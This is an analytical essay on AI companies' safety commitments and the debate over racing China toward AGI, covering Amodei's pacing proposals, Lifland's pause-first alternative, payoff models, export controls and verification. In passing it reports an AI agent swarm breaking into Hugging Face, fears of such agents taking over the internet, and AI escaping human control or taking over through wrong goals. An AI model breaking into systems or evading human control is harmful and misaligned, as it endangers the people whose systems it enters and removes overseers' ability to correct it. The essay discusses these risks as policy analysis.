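Every current promise that could stop a company for a long time depends on its rivals, and the unconditional promises require relatively little delay. Only Anthropic's 2023 promise was both unconditional and able to stop a company for a long time, and it lasted less than two and a half years. Fear of being overtaken is a natural explanation for this pattern, but a company that cared only about profit would make the same choices.

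### Fear or commercial motive

Whether a company fears a bad winner or wants profits, it usually has reason to stay ahead. The two motives lead to different choices in two situations. If a careful, friendly rival is about to win, a company that only feared a bad winner could step aside, while one that wanted the profits would keep going. If a company is so far ahead that no rival can catch up soon, it no longer needs to hurry out of fear, but it may still want to sell its product as early as possible. Rotblat faced the second situation in 1944 and left the Manhattan Project, which showed that his fear had been real.

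OpenAI's charter covers the first situation and Anthropic's appendix covers the second. These promises are more informative than general statements about safety because a company interested only in profit would have less reason to make them. But it is easy to make a promise about a situation that may never arise, and both companies left themselves room to decide that it has not arisen. A long delay by a company that was clearly ahead would be better evidence of its motives.

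Anthropic's case for staying in the race makes commercial and safety motives even harder to separate. If responsible developers need to be at the front to do useful safety research, commercial success is also a means to safety. The company can sincerely believe this, but the same argument would justify almost any profitable decision. Caution can also serve Anthropic's commercial interests, because harm caused by its AI could lead to what the prospectus for its planned share sale calls "significant and unpredictable legal claims."

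Companies' private actions can be more revealing than their public statements. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, pointed out that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, who opposes binding limits on AI. The donation alone doesn't show what they wanted, since donors can have many reasons to support a president. According to Duball, The New York Times obtained company emails showing that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing, and reported that staff had raised security concerns months before the Hugging Face break-in. The pressure to move quickly could have come from fear of a rival or from a sales target.

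Anthropic's policy could eventually produce a more useful document. If the company judges the industry's overall risk to be high but goes ahead partly because other developers' systems are dangerous anyway, it must publish a report explaining how its rivals' models and safeguards compare with its own and how the comparison affected its decision. If the comparison played a major part, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission. Anthropic can redact sensitive details, but it would still have to explain why it thought a particular rival was worse, and outsiders could check some of its reasons.

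## The dispute over racing a rival state

No Chinese company signed the White House accord, and many Americans argue that slowing down would let China win the race. Mahnken (2025) told a House committee that the United States could fail if its fears slowed it enough for China to overtake it. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, endorsed President Trump's view that whoever wins AI wins. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), called for a new Manhattan Project and requested multiyear contracts and funding for AI, cloud and data centre companies.

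In its strongest form, the case for racing has four premises:

1. Whoever first controls AGI can use it to gain lasting dominance over everyone else.
2. China would abuse that dominance, or would cause a disaster through carelessness.
3. China will race whatever the United States does.
4. The United States can race and still make its AI safe enough.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if dominance doesn't last, the United States can tolerate coming second for a while. And if China would hold back when the United States did, holding back would be safer than racing.

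### Slowing down by no more than the lead

Amodei largely accepts the first three premises, but in his September essay he gives two reasons for thinking that AI is now advancing too fast to be safe. Progress has sped up sharply since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the whole internet. He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

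His plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Anthropic has promised to do this regardless of what other companies decide. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of AI development, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

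Amodei's fear of China limits how far he would slow down. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him as writing that Chinese projects "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing". Even if they avoided those risks, he argues, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead.

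To lengthen that lead, Amodei asked the US government to block sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. He also wants it to act against chip smugglers and stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres in other countries, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Amodei expects such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

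In Part 2, published on 30 November, Amodei calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. He proposes a law that would include a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day waiting period itself.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, estimated how much these measures would delay AI development. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. A 14-day period would delay them by about two and four weeks, respectively. These are the middle values of wide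 ranges, and they assume that companies apply the rule to every improvement.

### How long the lead is

Mahmood told a House committee in April 2026 that people generally consider Chinese AI to be about seven months behind American AI. If that is right, the United States could adopt the longer waiting period and still be ahead when AI became able to do most office work. Fear of China is therefore a weak argument against a delay of that length, but a stronger one against a pause of several years.

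If the United States leads by seven months, it can delay by a total of seven months before China catches up, whether it pauses or slows down. For example, if American companies went at half speed while Chinese companies continued at full speed, the lead would run out after 14 months. American companies would by then have made seven months' progress, leaving them seven months behind where they would otherwise have been.

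If American companies slowed down, Chinese ones might slow down too, contrary to what this calculation assumes. *Against racing to AGI* points out that catching up is easier than pushing the frontier forward, partly because a follower can train its model on a better model's answers (distillation), so a slower leader gives its followers less to copy. Amodei wants the government to crack down on distillation, while China's commerce ministry denies that Chinese companies are doing it on an industrial scale.

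Others think the lead is shorter or disappearing. The Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* claims that Chinese developers have closed the gap with substantial help from the Communist Party. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, has said China could catch up as soon as this year. Neither Delangue nor Mahmood is a neutral judge, since Delangue's company hosts open models, many of them Chinese, and Mahmood was asking Congress for tougher measures against China.

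The gap may instead be larger now than the April figure. In November, ABC News's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If all American companies had doubled their speed and Chinese ones had not, the gap would have grown each month by a month of progress at the old pace.

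In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left to use for safety when it needs it. If that is right and China is seven months behind, Anthropic's closest rival is another American company, and that company, rather than China, keeps Anthropic from slowing down for more than a month. An agreement among American companies could make most of the other six months available for safety.

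### Whether the winner would dominate

Supporters of racing expect AGI to automate most work, including research, and so speed up every other technology. A country with a large enough economic and technical advantage could turn it into military superiority. If AI also improves itself, a small lead could grow into a huge one within months. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake".

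*Against racing to AGI* doubts that a small lead would be enough. Suppose AI advances through a series of numbered levels. A country with AI at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. To dominate, the winner must get far ahead and stay there, while its rivals have several ways to catch up or hold it back:

- They can steal the model. On a scale of security from 1 to 5, AI companies are probably at 2 or 3, and only level 5 would protect against a determined attack by a powerful state.
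- They can sabotage the project, or even bomb the data centres.
- They can make more weapons. Military strength depends on numbers as well as quality, and progress in robotics has been fairly slow.

Bauschard similarly argues, about Amodei's drones, that a better AI model doesn't supply the minerals, factories, energy and trained units that an air force needs. China could lead in robotics and factory automation while the United States led in military software, so "leading in AI" may not mean much unless we know which ability would let one side defeat the other. But available estimates put the number of American data centres at more than ten times China's.

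AI might still make one country dominant by finding much more efficient ways to train its successors, or by helping its owner defend against theft. The faster progress that Amodei describes makes a large lead more plausible than it was in 2025, when *Against racing to AGI* came out. But faster progress also makes AI harder to control, and a country that has lost control of its AI cannot use it to dominate another. Bauschard accuses Amodei of overlooking this, because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control but assumes that China would be able to control it as a weapon.

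The case for racing is weaker if the winner might not achieve dominance, because the United States could then expect to gain less by winning and lose less if China won. A country that came second without being conquered could still catch up.

### What China would do with the technology

The American Foreign Policy Council's *Defense Technology Briefing Issue 26* describes China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 and its system for sharing technology between civilian industry and the military. A witness told the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) that China has a strategy to displace the American-led order and wants to be able to defeat US forces. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei pointed to China's autocratic government and high-tech surveillance in January 2026 and wrote, "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me."

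Critics reply that a government can repress its own people without threatening other countries. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression by their government. An American lead would not protect them, because China could monitor its citizens using AI much weaker than the best American models. To protect them, the United States would have to use its lead to change how China governs itself, which would give the Chinese government even more reason to fear losing.

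*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an American monopoly on superintelligence could produce a dictator in the United States. Amodei has some sympathy with this worry. In January he ranked AI companies as the next risk after authoritarian governments, because they control large data centres and the best models, and can influence millions of users.

The claim that China would be more careless has less evidence. Bauschard calls Amodei's argument "more asserted than demonstrated". The Chinese reply is not much better supported. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites China's role in international conferences on AI governance, which is little evidence of how Chinese companies test their models. It also says that people have downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times.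 Those downloads may spread the benefits of AI, but a developer can't recall an open model that turns out to be dangerous.

The easing-off rule depends on the difference between the two countries, and the American side is not reassuring either. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less severe, have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would do what people intend. If both countries are careless, neither has a good reason to race because the other is reckless, and the argument for racing has to rest on hostility.

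### Whether China will race regardless

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that if democratic countries stopped developing AI, authoritarian ones "would simply keep going". He wrote that the technology is too valuable and that nobody could enforce an agreement to stop.

*Against racing to AGI* gives reasons to doubt that China was racing to AGI in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and Chinese companies were publishing their models, which a country in a serious race would be unlikely to allow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), by the same two authors and a third, repeats this judgement and reports the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a race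 with China. Much of the lobbying came from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes there is a race.

The evidence on both sides is hard to interpret. A plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is not necessarily a plan to build superintelligence first, since a country can also lead by using AI in its factories and hospitals. Low investment doesn't prove a lack of ambition either, because a country that wants to race but can't get the chips might look much like one that doesn't want to. Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese companies lack computing power because of American export controls, weaker domestic chips and less access to capital.

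#### When holding back pays

*Against racing to AGI* models the choice as a game between two countries, each of which can race or hold back. It starts from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to have in mind, then lowers two of them. It argues that a race between both countries is worth less because it is more dangerous than supporters think, and that racing alone is worth less because it may not bring dominance.

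| Own choice | Supporters' view: rival holds back | Supporters' view: rival races | Revised view: rival holds back | Revised view: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Supporters think racing is better than holding back, whatever the rival does. On the revised view, racing is still better if the rival races, but the two are equally good if the rival holds back. A country that could not influence its rival would therefore still have a reason to race, even if it accepted both changes.

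So the case for restraint depends on how China would respond. Suppose China is certain to race if the United States does. With the revised payoffs, racing is then worth 1 to the United States, and holding back is worth 3 if China also holds back and 0 if China races. Holding back is better if the chance of China holding back too is more than one in three. With the supporters' own payoffs, the chance would have to be more than two in three.

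The paper warns against taking the exact numbers seriously, because its argument depends only on their order. But the calculation shows why it matters whether China will race "regardless". If American racing would persuade China that it had to race too, the belief that China will race could be self-fulfilling.

The paper takes no position on what a country should do if it were certain that its rival would race regardless, and it doesn't consider such certainty realistic. It notes that a disaster such as human extinction could be much worse than a rival's dominance. If a race between the two countries would be worse than Chinese dominance, the United States should hold back even if it knew that China would not.

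### Whether racing leaves enough safety

Aschenbrenner argued that racing could make AI safer, because a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead to do more safety work at the most dangerous point. In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei made the related argument that if the two countries are neck and neck, nothing will stop either from pushing ahead. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it hoped democracies would have a commanding lead by 2028 to avoid such a race. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports part of this reasoning, since the leader in the model can be as careful as its lead allows.

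Supporters also argue that slowing AI down would slow safety research, because safety researchers need advanced AI to study and to help them with their work.

*Against racing to AGI* answers that time matters even if this is true. If a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study AI at each level before companies replace it. Tests for danger are also of little use to a country that will not stop when an AI fails one. Carlsmith (2026) argues similarly in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that even if AI does most of the safety research, it matters how long it has to do it.

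Technical research also addresses only some of the dangers. The paper lists five: AI that takes over because it has the wrong goals, people who misuse AI that works as they intend, a war to stop a rival from getting AGI, a series of disruptions that makes society collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI. If each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk would be about 23%. Completely solving the problem of giving AI the right goals would reduce that only to about 19%. The other dangers call for laws, negotiations and changes in institutions, which take more time than a race would allow.

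A country that commits to using its lead for safety must also keep that commitment once it is ahead. After racing for years because it could not bear to lose, it may find it hard to decide that its lead is long enough. Work on the Manhattan Project continued after Germany, the feared rival, had dropped out of the race.

### A pause before or after a deal

Lifland would reverse the order of Amodei's plan. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

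The two plans are more similar than they look. Both Amodei and Lifland want a deal with China, and neither would let China win if no deal is possible. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make superintelligence safe. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would help a lot, while Lifland thinks it will take many years to get the risk very low.

This difference explains much of the rest of the dispute. If two extra years are enough, a seven-month lead provides almost a third of that time, and wasting it on failed negotiations would be a serious loss. If ten years are necessary, the lead provides only about 6%. The United States would then have little chance of success without a deal, so it would make sense to spend three or four months of its lead trying to get one.

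Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland doesn't prove the longer estimate either, but the consequences of being wrong differ. If Lifland is too pessimistic, the benefits of AI will arrive later than they could have and the United States may lose part of its lead, whereas if Amodei is too optimistic, companies may build a superintelligence that nobody can control.

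#### What makes a deal difficult

Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks a wiser and better-coordinated civilization would restrain AI considerably. He wants governments to at least prepare the means to do so, which he calls "building the brakes". He writes that people who reject all restraint are in effect planning to die if humanity can survive only by slowing down.

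He sees serious obstacles, however. Inspectors can track large numbers of advanced chips, because the chips come from a very specialised supply chain, but they can't easily tell whether a few researchers have found a better algorithm. As algorithms improve, any chips that escape control become more useful. If a country had hidden chips with 1% of the computing power it needed to build a forbidden AI, and better algorithms cut that requirement by two-thirds every year, the hidden chips would be enough after a little over four years.

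Supervising progress is also harder than stopping it. Under a complete halt, inspectors need to confirm only that nobody is moving forward. If countries want to continue once they have made the next step safe, someone has to judge the evidence that it is safe. Carlsmith expects this to be difficult unless countries that don't trust each other share algorithms and other secrets.

He is most worried that restraint could concentrate power by bringing AI development under one authority, and that it could unwisely give ground to authoritarian governments. Opponents of racing fear that victory would also concentrate power. Neither policy avoids this problem by itself, and a deal would have to limit the power of whoever enforced it.

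### How China has responded

Days before Trump was due to meet the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, China's foreign ministry called Amodei's warning fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). Stan reports that the commerce ministry described the essay as further proof that the United States wanted technological dominance. But *Global Times*, which Stan cites, says the ministry responded to American accusations of distillation a few days before the essay came out, so the remarks Stan reports may not have been about Amodei.

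Global Times, a state newspaper, interviewed three Chinese experts, and their main objections deserve an answer even though the newspaper chose whom to interview. Xiang Ligang, who follows technology policy, said Amodei wants China's cooperation while trying to slow it down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said cheap Chinese open models threaten Anthropic's business. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, argued that an AI company becomes more valuable when people believe its technology will decide the future of civilization, because it is then seen as "strategic infrastructure."

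Xiang's objection is the most important for the plan. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that keeps it in second place permanently. Salib suggests that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade, so that China would be better off with a mutual slowdown than without one. The threat works only if the United States would withdraw it in return for a deal. If controls are meant to keep China behind no matter what it agrees to, they give China no reason to sign.

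Export controls may not keep China behind for long. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) compares them with Western controls on technology exports to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union obtained important technology but its economy could not make good use of it, whereas China is obtaining banned technology and building on it. Chan's testimony suggests that the controls still limit how much computing power Chinese companies have, but also push them to use it more efficiently.

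A longer lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China believed American companies were close to AGI, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late. A country that expects to lose has more reason to attack first the more complete the winner's dominance would be. On this danger, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), which describes a race to superintelligence as self-defeating.

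*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* gives reasons to doubt that China would go this far. Its leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, and attacking a nuclear-armed country over its data centres would be an enormous gamble. Those reasons would weaken if AI visibly began to improve itself very quickly.

There has been some cooperation, such as the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but it could help each government learn of the other's accidents, and perhaps make both more afraid of the technology. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that China needs to be properly scared of AI too. If China feared AI itself, it would have its own reason to be careful, and the United States would have less to fear from slowing down.

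### Facts and values

Most of the dispute is about facts: how long the American lead is, how China would respond to restraint, whether a lead brings dominance, and how much time safety work takes. People who want the same outcome can disagree about all of these.

Some of their disagreement is about values and would remain even if they agreed on every fact. Suppose everyone accepted that racing would raise the risk of human extinction by 10 percentage points and lower the risk of Chinese domination by 30. Racing would then be worthwhile only if Chinese domination were more than a third as bad as extinction. Someone who considers it half as bad would race, but someone who considers it a tenth as bad would not.

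But values make less difference when racing changes one risk much more than the other. If racing lowered the risk of Chinese domination by only 5 points, domination would have to be twice as bad as the disaster to justify racing. Hardly anyone who expects the disaster to be extinction could accept that domination would be twice as bad.

People also differ about whose interests count. *Against racing to AGI* is mainly about national self-interest, which it separates from the moral claim that an American victory would be better for the world. The moral claim is harder to defend, because its defenders have to count the interests of Chinese people and everyone else who would live under the winner's power. Delay raises a similar question. Amodei, whose father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. A long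 pause meant to reduce a risk to everyone, including people not yet born, could lead to the deaths of people who are ill now.

Amodei and Lifland have each named something that would change their minds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland would restart development if China refused a deal and seemed determined to race. Safety research may eventually provide the evidence Amodei would need, but the United States can hardly find out whether China would accept a deal without offering one that China has some reason to sign.
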